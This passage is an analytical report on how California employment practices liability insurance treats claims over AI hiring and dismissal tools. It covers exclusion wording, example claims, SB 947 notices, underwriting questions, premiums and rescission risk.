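Those figures are based on the assumption that the warehouse company's policy has no AI exclusion. If it had one that applied, the insurer could refuse to pay for the defense or the settlement, and the company would have to pay the whole $865,000.

An absolute AI exclusion removes coverage for any claim connected with the use of AI. A silent policy doesn't mention AI, so its ordinary terms determine whether a claim involving AI is covered. An express grant covers specified losses that AI causes. Most EPLI policies are silent, and a minority have an AI exclusion. Few express grants would help an employer sued by its staff or applicants.

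### How common each wording is in EPLI

In July 2026 Lucas Roberts, a broker at Burns & Wilcox, told Snape that AI exclusions appeared in closer to 10% of the EPLI market. In the same article, Chris Williams of Travelers said that the "vast majority" of EPLI policies do not distinguish between wrongful acts by humans and by AI. The two statements are consistent, but both are impressions from people who work in the market rather than counts of policies.

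No newer estimate for EPLI seems to have appeared by early December. In October, *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* (Snape, 2026) reported that the state's limits were making "potential exclusions" a higher priority for underwriters, which suggests that many insurers were still deciding whether to add them.

*AI Exclusions*, an article in the trade magazine Rough Notes, names AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE among the insurers that have developed wording to restrict AI claims. An insurer that has drafted an exclusion might not attach it to every policy. In a guide for buyers, Chubb calls AI a "multiplier of existing insured perils" and advises them to check their policies for "exclusion drift".

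An employer can probably still avoid an exclusion by negotiating or changing insurers. In the broker WTW's outlook *Employment practices liability*, Carter (2026) described the EPLI market as stable and competitive and expected it to remain so in 2026. But the employer has to notice the exclusion first. It is usually in the common terms of a package that combines EPLI with other policies, so someone who reads only the EPLI part could miss it. Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow coverage less visibly by revising definitions. Section 678.1 of California's Insurance Code offers some protection by generally requiring insurers to give at least 60 days' notice before renewing a commercial policy with coverage removed.

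### The general liability forms

Much of the news about AI exclusions concerns commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The Insurance Services Office published standard AI exclusions for these policies in July 2025, and insurers have been able to use them since January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes all three when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to coverage for products and finished work.

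*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, an association of insurance agents, shows that the forms are optional and that none amends an EPLI policy. The forms change little for employment claims, because general liability policies usually exclude those claims already.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were already in force. All but 123 involved the kinds of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, such as general liability, umbrella, and errors and omissions (E&O).

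These are filings with regulators, so they don't show how many customers have the exclusion. They may also leave out surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file their forms with the states. Big I notes that some of those insurers were already using AI exclusions. These numbers can't be used as figures for EPLI.

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions (E&O) policies. The E&O exclusions could still hurt employers indirectly, because a vendor that promises to indemnify an employer for a biased tool may rely mainly on its own E&O policy to pay.

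### Reading an absolute exclusion

The insurer Berkley introduced the best-known absolute exclusion in 2025. Berkley wrote it for E&O, for directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders, and for fiduciary insurance, which covers the people who run benefit plans. Berkley did not write the exclusion for EPLI, but Fenwick reports that similar wording now appears in EPLI policies.

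The exclusion applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to the text reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. How much coverage it removes depends on what counts as AI and how close a claim's connection to it has to be.

Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that uses its input to infer how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. This definition covers far more than chatbots, including the call center's game if a model infers from people's play which applicants to recommend.

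The software that scored Dana is harder to classify. It did only arithmetic, dividing scans by hours and comparing the result with a target. The insurer could argue that the software inferred a recommendation from the scan data. Dana's employer would answer that on this reading an ordinary payroll program is also AI. The software can therefore be an ADS under SB 947, whose definition includes "data analytics", without being AI under the exclusion. National Law Review expects many such disputes, because the brokers, claims handlers and judges who must apply the exclusion's definition rarely know how a given system works.

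California courts have generally read "arising out of" as broadly in exclusions as in promises of coverage. In *Acceptance Insurance Co. v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), a case about a promise of coverage, the California Court of Appeal said the phrase requires only a "minimal causal connection or incidental relationship". This weakens the argument in Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a blog post by lawyers who represent policyholders, that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and have refused to apply them to claims with only a remote link to the excluded conduct. The call center's applicants lost their chance because of the game, so their claim would arise out of AI on almost any reading.

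Other exclusions use a narrower definition of AI with an even looser connection. Haynes Boone, another law firm that advises policyholders, quotes one from an actual policy:

| | Berkley | Policy quoted by Haynes Boone | CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any system that infers how to generate outputs | Generative AI | Generative AI |
| Required connection | "Based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | "Based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | "Arising out of" |
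| Whose use counts | Anyone's | The insured's | Not limited to the insured's |

A game that only scores applicants probably isn't generative AI, so an employer with the policy Haynes Boone quotes would have a good argument for coverage of the call center claim. The employer would have more trouble getting coverage if a recruiter had used a chatbot to summarize résumés.

Berkley's exclusion also lists inadequate AI policies or training, and violations of any law that regulates AI use. If an EPLI insurer adopted the same wording, an employer would probably lose coverage for a claim that it had no procedure for checking AI scores, as well as any coverage it had for defending an SB 947 citation over an AI system.

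### The polished dismissal letter

Suppose a manager decides to dismiss a 58-year-old employee for missing deadlines, writes a letter, and asks a chatbot to improve the wording. The employee sues for age discrimination.

Under Berkley's wording, the employer should keep its coverage if the chatbot only corrected the letter's grammar. The manager had already made the decision, and the employee would have lost the job however the letter was worded, so the chatbot didn't cause any part of the claim.

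The answer could change if the chatbot added a sentence about the company's need for "fresh energy" and the employee cited it as proof of age bias. The insurer could then argue that the claim is partly based on AI-generated content. The employer would reply that the claim is about the dismissal and the letter is only evidence, since any bias the manager had existed before the chatbot wrote it. The employer could also cite *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), in which the California Supreme Court held that a liability policy covers a loss with two independent causes even if it excludes one of them.

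An exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI is more dangerous here, because "involving" arguably requires no causal connection. The employer would have to argue that nobody buying EPLI would expect to lose coverage over the wording of a letter. *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal*, from the consumer group United Policyholders, makes a similar argument about a professional who used AI for marketing and was later sued for malpractice. A court would probably be sympathetic, but the employer might have to pay for its own defense until the court ruled.

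### An allegation the employer denies

A rejected applicant might allege that software screened her out because of her age, while the employer says a recruiter read every résumé. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. But Berkley's exclusion applies to "actual or alleged" use of AI, so the allegation alone may trigger it, even if it is false. Roberts similarly said that if a claim alleges "at any point" that AI was used to discriminate, the insurer could say it is "off the claim".

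An employer could thus lose its coverage because the applicant's lawyer wrongly guessed that it used AI. Its best protection is the insurer's duty to defend a suit that includes both covered and excluded claims. If the applicant also alleged that the recruiter mocked her age in an interview, the insurer would probably have to defend both claims at first.

The applicant's lawyer also has a reason not to mention AI, since an insured employer can usually pay a larger settlement. Leaving AI out of the complaint is fairly easy in a disparate treatment suit about one manager's motives, but in a disparate impact suit over an AI tool, the complaint will have to describe the tool.

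### A tool with hidden AI

In the last case, an employer has used the same applicant-tracking software for years. The vendor adds an AI ranking in a routine update without telling its customers, and applicants later sue over the ranking.

Not knowing about a vendor's bias helps the employer under section 533, but it probably doesn't matter under Berkley's exclusion, which applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity" and to any product the insured uses that incorporates AI.

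An exclusion limited to the insured's own use of AI would give the employer a better argument for coverage. The employer could say that the vendor used AI while it used only tracking software. The insurer would respond that anyone who uses a product also uses the technology inside it. The insurer's argument seems somewhat stronger if recruiters saw the ranking and acted on it, but courts should resolve real doubt in the employer's favor.

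### What a post-use notice could give the insurer

SB 947's post-use notice states that the employer primarily relied on an ADS, so an insurer with an AI exclusion could use the notice as evidence against coverage. This is an inference from the wording of the law and the exclusions, and no insurer or lawyer seems to have published the argument yet.

The notice would help the insurer most in proving the connection, because "primarily relied" is a much closer link than the minimal one that "arising out of" requires. The notice goes to the employee, so the employee's lawyer will probably attach it to the complaint.

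Dana's employer could send the notice and still argue that its software only did arithmetic, because the notice wouldn't prove that the system was AI. An employer that ranked its staff with a machine-learning model couldn't make that argument. The human check that SB 947 requires wouldn't help that employer avoid Berkley's exclusion, which has no exception for AI output that a person has confirmed.

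This gives employers with an exclusion an incentive to omit the notice. Omitting it risks a $500 penalty for each violation, while sending it could help the insurer avoid paying $750,000 in the warehouse company's case. Omitting it would still be unwise, because the employer would lose its defense that it complied with SB 947. The insurer could also learn about the software without the notice, since policies normally require the employer to cooperate in investigating a claim. Removing the exclusion before July 2027 would solve the problem.

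Rejected applicants don't get a post-use notice. But from January 2027, the privacy agency's rules may require larger businesses to notify applicants before using automated technology, and an insurer could use that notice in much the same way.

### How well a silent policy protects an employer

If an EPLI policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer would need another reason to refuse a claim over a biased tool. Williams said that EPLI coverage would apply if a company's AI guidelines led to a discrimination suit. *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a guide from the law firm Jones Day, says slightly more cautiously that discrimination by an AI hiring tool "may" fall under EPLI or D&O insurance.

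Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) use the Workday case to show why EPLI matters for AI hiring. The case is a somewhat awkward example because the applicants sued only Workday, the vendor, and the point applies much better to Workday's customers.

EPLI policies' definitions of a "wrongful act" seem to cover discrimination by most hiring tools. The company itself is insured, and people at the company chose the tool, set the cutoff and let it reject applicants. A disparate impact claim challenges that practice, and nobody has to have made each rejection personally. *We audited six policy lines for silent AI gaps*, a newsletter from the broker Lion Specialty, argues instead that the definitions assume a human made the decision, so discrimination by an algorithm may not trigger coverage. That argument is a little stronger for a system like Luna, the AI agent that ran the San Francisco store, if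 the policy covers only acts by named categories of people, but an employer would still have a good case that Luna's acts were the company's.

An insurer may add an AI exclusion when it renews a policy that does not mention AI. Because EPLI policies are claims-made, the new exclusion can remove coverage for decisions the employer made while the old policy was in force. Policyholder Pulse suggests looking to earlier policies without the exclusion, but its advice is about policies that cover past events no matter when the claim arrives, and EPLI policies normally don't work that way. An employer that already knows of a likely claim, such as one over the call center's selection ratio, may be able to keep its coverage by reporting a "circumstance" to the insurer before the renewal.

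### Express coverage for AI

Some insurers now explicitly promise to cover AI. Counterpart, which designs policies backed by insurers such as Markel and Aspen, offers coverage for biased outputs and "flawed hiring recommendations", according to Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage*. FF News' *Leading Insurtech, Counterpart, Addresses Critical Coverage Gap With Affirmative AI Coverage* also mentions AI-related discrimination claims.

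Counterpart added this coverage to its professional liability products, which mainly cover mistakes in services for clients, so it may not help an employer with an AI exclusion. A recruiting firm could use it if a client complained about a biased shortlist. The call center, sued by its own applicants, probably couldn't, and would need written confirmation that the policy covers claims by its applicants and employees.

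Stand-alone AI insurance is also available. National Law Review mentions one product from Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's insurance market, and others from Munich Re. It describes them as protection for "certain AI exposures", which may not include discrimination. Fenwick says such products are at an early stage and not yet widely adopted. It also warns that an express grant of AI coverage can narrow coverage if it lists specific AI losses and the insurer treats the list as complete.

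A large employer could set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns, to pay claims that an AI exclusion removes from its ordinary policies. The captive pays with the employer's own money, so it mostly helps companies that can afford the loss. For other employers, it would be simpler and probably more useful to have the EPLI policy confirm that it covers claims over employment decisions made with automated systems.

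### The insurers' case

The best argument for excluding AI is that one faulty tool can cause many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection system approves an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

The same thing could happen in hiring. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 employers, and each has a 2% chance of a $1 million claim each year. The insurer expects 20 claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never see more than 35.

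Now suppose 300 of those employers use the same hiring tool, and their 2% risk is the chance that a flaw in the tool leads to a claim against each of them. The insurer still expects an average of 20 claims a year, 14 from the other employers and six from this group. But in a year when the flaw comes to light, it can expect about 314 claims costing $314 million, and it could run out of money even if it set the average premium correctly.

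Real losses would probably be less synchronized than that. The employers that Bommasani and colleagues studied shared a vendor, but each position had its own model, and only some models had an adverse impact. Even so, many employers could face the same kind of problem in the same few years.

Insurers also have little claims history. Williams told Snape that AI-related employment claims had emerged but were not yet numerous. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% increase in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. That figure is weak support for an EPLI exclusion because it covers all kinds of AI-related lawsuits, including many over patents and copyright.

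Joe Lam, who helped write the general liability forms at Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". For an employer, a policy that covers harassment and ordinary dismissals but not AI is better than no policy. This argument is weaker for EPLI while most insurers still compete for customers and sell policies that do not mention AI.

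### The case against broad wording

In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Doyle also pointed to "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers cite the same lack of claims as a reason for caution, which is a reasonable argument for limiting how much they promise to pay but doesn't show that the losses will be large.

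Doyle's colleague Nick Studer made the more important objection, that where AI is a new version of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of a loss. Employment claims fit this description well. If a manager reads an AI score, talks to a supervisor and then dismisses someone out of prejudice, no clear line separates the AI part of the claim from the human part. Marsh has an interest here, since brokers serve the companies that buy insurance, but the objection still holds.

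Policyholder lawyers add that as AI spreads through ordinary business, a broad exclusion could "swallow" the coverage the customer paid for, and that courts won't enforce an exclusion that does. This argument isn't very strong for EPLI yet, because an employer with an absolute AI exclusion would still have coverage if a supervisor harassed an employee. The argument will become stronger if software plays some part in nearly every hiring and dismissal decision.

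Absolute exclusions remove far more coverage than the insurers' own argument justifies. A shared hiring model can produce hundreds of claims at once, but these exclusions can also remove coverage for a dispute over one dismissal letter that a chatbot polished. An insurer worried about a flaw in a common tool could instead cap what it pays for claims over automated screening, or exclude a particular product, and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may choose to charge extra premium for AI risks instead of excluding them.

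## How insurers assess and price the risk

An insurer that charges for AI risk instead of excluding it has to estimate what the risk will cost. On October 6, 2026, Snape reported in Insurance Business that California's new limits were leading underwriters to give higher priority to vendor contracts, human oversight and potential exclusions. But underwriters have had few AI-related claims to learn from, and some of their application forms don't yet include questions for employers about AI.

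### Estimating the cost of a hiring tool

An underwriter estimates how often an employer will have claims and how much each will cost. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, and the premium has to cover that plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

Suppose an employer with 50 staff has a 4% chance each year of an ordinary claim, which would cost the insurer $150,000 on average after the retention. The expected loss is $6,000. If the insurer plans to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, it charges $10,000. The employer then starts screening applicants with an online game, and the underwriter guesses that this adds a 0.5% chance of a group claim that uses up the policy's $1 million limit. That adds $5,000 to the expected loss.

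| What the employer reports | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| No hiring tool | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| A hiring tool with no bias test or vendor indemnity | $11,000 | $18,333 |
| The same tool, with a vendor indemnity capped at $120,000 | $10,400 | $17,333 |
| The same tool, with a bias test that halves the chance of a group claim | $8,500 | $14,167 |

A claim that the underwriter expects once every 200 years raises the premium by 83%. On these assumptions, a good bias test is worth far more to the insurer than a capped indemnity.

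The 0.5% estimate is the weak point because nobody has the claims history to support it. The premium for the untested tool should be $11,667 if the true chance is 0.1% and $43,333 if it is 2%.

### What underwriters ask

*Employment Practices Liability Insurance Solutions* (2026), from the insurance agents' association IIABCal, is an application form for small California employers. Applicants must report past claims, planned layoffs, and whether they train managers on harassment and discrimination. Chubb's *The ForeFront Portfolio for Private Companies* (2024) also requires staff turnover and salary ranges. Employers with more than 500 employees must tell Chubb whether outside lawyers review their dismissals. Neither form's EPLI questions mention AI, but both forms are older than SB 947, so later editions may mention it.

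According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, the insurer Philadelphia Indemnity asked on one application what share of a business's revenue came from AI software or services, and whether the business used generative AI to produce original content. An employer could answer both questions accurately without revealing that it uses a game to reject most of its job applicants.

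Underwriters are more likely to question larger employers directly about hiring tools. Rik Goyton, a broker at CAC Specialty, said in Risk & Insurance's *Highlighting the Urgent Need for Updated D&O and EPLI Policies* (2024) that underwriters had asked about AI in all of his recent EPLI submissions, including whether companies used it to scan résumés or interview candidates. *Spotlight*, from the broker Lockton, reports that by mid-2026 some insurers also wanted to know which tools a company had approved, who could use them and for what, how vendor contracts dealt with AI, and whether staff could escalate complaints about it. It adds that many insurers still seem satisfied with what companies tell them now.

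### How the answers change the estimate

A hiring tool mostly affects how large a claim could be. Mike Sisk, who heads management and professional liability underwriting at Philadelphia Insurance, said in Risk & Insurance's *11 Professional Liability Questions for Mike Sisk of Philadelphia Insurance* (2026) that one AI tool can affect thousands of applicants or workers and lead to a class action. A tool that recommends dismissals affects fewer people but probably has more effect on the number of claims. Chris Williams of Travelers told IA Magazine that most EPLI claims come from layoffs and firings.

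**Human review.** From July 2027 an underwriter can ask a California employer for its records of the reviews that SB 947 requires. A reviewer who sees only the score deserves little credit, because people closely followed biased recommendations in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. For hiring, employers will often have to answer that nobody checks most rejections. Lynette Lyngaas, an underwriter at Nationwide, said in *8 EPL Questions for Nationwide's Lynette Lyngaas* (Risk & Insurance, 2024) that a person can't feasibly review every candidate an AI system processes.

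Several large insurers told the broker Brown & Brown that indemnity agreements with AI vendors insulate employers from legal action, according to its 2023 article *Artificial Intelligence, Hiring Practices & EPLI*. The call center's capped indemnity shows that this is too optimistic. Lyngaas pointed out that an employer can't easily defend a disparate impact claim without the vendor's methodology, and the vendor may not help. A contract that guarantees access to the vendor's data could reduce the cost of a claim even if the vendor pays nothing toward it.

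**Employees in California.** Chubb's form has a separate line for the number of employees in California and groups most other states together. An employer with more California employees has more people who can sue under FEHA, which does not cap damages, and more dismissals subject to SB 947.

### AI-related claims so far

EPLI brokers and underwriters have described few AI-related claims, although the most recent accounts suggest that the number is rising. In August 2023 the broker Aon had seen no notable increase in such suits (*Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Two years later Talene Carter of WTW still hadn't seen a rise, and Mary Anne Mullin of the insurer QBE said that most lawsuits were against the companies that make AI tools. Mullin expected claims to "trickle down" to employers (both quoted in Banham, *The Double-Edged Sword of AI in HR*, 2025).

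Munich Re Specialty reported in Peters (2026), *AI-driven layoffs raising EPL risks in 2026*, that claims from automated HR tools were growing. This is consistent with Williams's remark in July that such claims were not yet numerous. Neither gave a count, and no insurer seems to have released figures on how many AI-related EPLI claims it has paid or what they cost.

Surveys are a poor substitute for claims data because they measure what respondents expect rather than what happened. *Managing Legal and Insurance Risks When Using AI in Hiring*, published by Today's General Counsel, reports that more than half of the respondents to a QBE survey expected AI-related HR claims within a year. Discrimination charges filed with the EEOC rose from about 61,000 in 2021 to 88,531 in 2024, an increase of 45% rather than the 9.2% that IA Magazine gives. On the available evidence, hardly any of that increase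 can be attributed to AI.

AI may also be increasing claims against employers that don't use it. Lockton's *Executive Risk* (2026) describes an uptick in demands and lawsuits that people without lawyers draft with AI. Lockton finds these claims harder to defend in some ways, and it is unsettled whether the defense can obtain the claimants' prompts.

There is little evidence on how large a typical AI claim against an employer will be. Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* argues that jurors will be deeply skeptical of AI decisions when claims reach trial. If so, insurers have another reason to settle early, which will leave them with few verdicts to use in setting prices.

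### Premiums and retentions in 2026

There also seems to be no recent public average for the cost of an employment claim in California, so the best available evidence is what insurers charge. IIABCal's program, which Houston Casualty Company insures, has a published price list:

| Employees | Premium for a $250,000 limit | Premium for a $1 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | $2,035 | $2,941 |
| 46–50 | $6,509 | $10,299 |
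| 96–100 | $12,036 | $16,866 |

Quadrupling the limit raises these premiums by only 40% to 58%, which suggests that the insurer expects most claims to cost well under $250,000. A flaw in a hiring tool could produce the kind of large claim that the insurer appears to consider rare.

An employer with up to 75 employees normally has a $5,000 deductible under this program. It rises to $15,000 if the employer has a location in Los Angeles, Orange or San Francisco County. These terms are for fairly low-risk employers, because the program excludes businesses with any employment claim in the past three years and industries such as hospitals, hotels and staffing agencies.

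EPLI prices changed little nationally in 2026. WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025) forecast that they would stay flat or rise by up to 5%, and Lockton gave the same range in mid-2026. Lockton also reported that many insurers think EPLI is underpriced given their current claims, but that the amount of coverage available hadn't materially changed. Employers with poor claims records or in places insurers consider difficult could see increases just above 10%.

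Insurers have been raising retentions more than prices. CRC Group's *EPL REDY® Index Q1 2026* (2026) reports that many California employers with clean records were renewing at the same price, but underwriters were increasingly setting separate, higher retentions for California or for class actions. For an employer with a hiring tool, a class action retention could matter more than a 5% price increase. None of these sources attributes a specific part of the price or retention to AI, and the 2026 figures are too early to reflect the signing of SB 947.

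### When a bias audit becomes evidence

Sisk expects employers that can show strong governance, human oversight, bias testing and thorough documentation to be the most likely to avoid AI-related litigation. In the same interview, he agreed that a screening tool may produce biased results that are "in fact documented". A bias test can also create a record of biased results.

Chubb's application form makes this worse. It requires a company buying EPLI for the first time to state whether it knows of any fact that could reasonably be expected to lead to a claim. Chubb then excludes any claim arising from such a fact, whether or not the company disclosed it. If the call center had calculated its 0.60 selection ratio before applying, it would probably have no coverage for a suit over that ratio, but if it had never run the test, it could truthfully answer that it knew of no such fact and would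 probably be covered.

Insurers therefore encourage bias tests but give first-time buyers a reason to postpone them until after the policy starts. They could fix this by agreeing to cover claims over a disparity that the employer found through testing and corrected within, say, 90 days. An insurer would reasonably refuse to cover claims from applicants the tool had already rejected, since that loss may have happened before the sale, but it could still cover claims from anyone who applied afterward.

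An employer that already has EPLI is in a better position because it can report the ratio to its current insurer as a circumstance. Chubb doesn't require the statement for coverage the applicant already has.

Having a lawyer direct the test may keep the results out of court, as it did for Workday. But the employer can't rely on a secret test to prove that it was careful, and showing the results to an underwriter could waive the privilege. A sensible compromise is for the employer to have a lawyer direct the first test, fix any problems, and then run a second test that it is willing to show to anyone.

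### Wrong answers and unrecorded tools

An employer that gives a wrong answer about AI on its application can lose the whole policy, because section 359 of California's Insurance Code says an insurer may rescind a policy if the applicant made a false statement on a material point. Rescission cancels the policy from the start, so the insurer returns the premium and owes nothing on any claim. Under section 334, a fact is material if it would probably and reasonably have influenced the insurer's decision, even if it is unrelated to the eventual claim. So in principle, an insurer could rescind over an undisclosed hiring tool after an employee sues for harassment.

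The risk is greatest when managers use tools that the company hasn't recorded. Suppose the warehouse company's application asks whether it uses AI in employment decisions, and the human resources director answers no, but a supervisor has been pasting productivity records into a chatbot and asking whom to dismiss. Several of the 30 people dismissed then sue. If the insurer can rescind the policy, the company pays the full $865,000 instead of $115,000.

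Whether the insurer can rescind depends heavily on the policy form. IIABCal's wording doesn't attribute one person's knowledge to anyone else. The policy is void for the company only if its chair, president, chief executive or chief financial officer knew that an answer was untrue, so the supervisor's knowledge wouldn't count. Chubb's wording is riskier for the company. The signers declare that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge "after reasonable inquiry", and an insurer could argue that an inquiry that never reached the supervisors wasn't reasonable.

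The company could also argue that the question was unclear. Law360 points out that Philadelphia Indemnity's questions didn't meaningfully define AI, and that insurers may not specify whether they are asking about vendors' systems or what period the answer covers. It's also unclear whether a supervisor's use of a personal chatbot account counts as the company's use of AI.

Another defense is that the answer made no difference to the insurer. Haynes Boone's *5 Issues for Policyholders Pursuing Recovery Litigation to Consider* suggests that materiality becomes more objective when an insurer underwrites by algorithm, because the policyholder can examine what the algorithm took into account. A fixed price list supports a similar argument. IIABCal's standard premiums depend on headcount and the policy limit, and IIABCal doesn't ask about AI, so its insurer would struggle to show that an employer's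 chatbot would have changed the terms.

SB 947 will make wrong answers easier to discover. An employer that tells its insurer it uses no automated tools and later sends dismissed employees post-use notices will have contradicted itself in writing. The Law360 article advises companies to agree on a definition of AI with the insurer, ask every department what it uses, state what they couldn't find out from vendors, and date their answers. California employers will have to do much of this work anyway to comply with SB 947.

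### Could insurers regulate workplace AI?

Insurers already influence how employers treat their staff. IIABCal requires applicants to have anti-harassment and anti-discrimination policies and to train their staff, or to fix any gap within 30 days of buying coverage. Allyson Benda of CRC Group told Araullo that many underwriters now require sexual harassment training. For automated decisions, insurers could similarly require bias tests or a written record of each human review.

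Such conditions could add a good deal to SB 947, because its penalties are small and its enforcement is optional. An insurer with $1 million at stake has a stronger financial reason to care whether the employer checked a biased score. It also sees claims from many employers, so it might notice a faulty tool before any one of them does.

Competition makes it difficult for insurers to impose conditions. Brown & Brown describes abundant capacity and aggressive competition among insurers in *2026 Market Trends*, so an employer that dislikes one insurer's conditions can probably find another that doesn't impose them. Lockton notes that Mayflower Specialty sells a policy that applies when another insurer denies an AI-related employment claim. Harassment training became a common condition despite competition, but it is cheap and easy to standardize, whereas a bias test has to be specific to the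 tool and the job.

Insurers also can't yet tell which precautions work. Without claims data, an insurer that gives a 20% discount for human review may be rewarding employers whose reviewers approve everything. A 50-person company pays about $10,300 a year for $1 million of coverage. That premium is too small to cover an inspection of the company's software, so the insurer mostly has to trust the employer's answers on the application. The threat of rescission discourages lying, but insurers rescind policies only after a claim, and the threat doesn't prevent honest mistakes by employers that misunderstand their own tools.

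An insurer's interests also differ from those of employees, because it wants to avoid paying claims, which isn't the same as preventing unfair dismissals. If Dana loses a job because of a broken scanner and has no claim that the policy covers, the insurer bears no loss. Many small employers have no EPLI, according to Sisk, although SB 947 applies to them.

Insurers are therefore most likely to have real influence over large employers, whose premiums can pay for a proper review and whose hiring tools could produce the largest claims. Small employers seem more likely to get a few extra questions on the application than real supervision, at least while insurers are competing this hard for their business.
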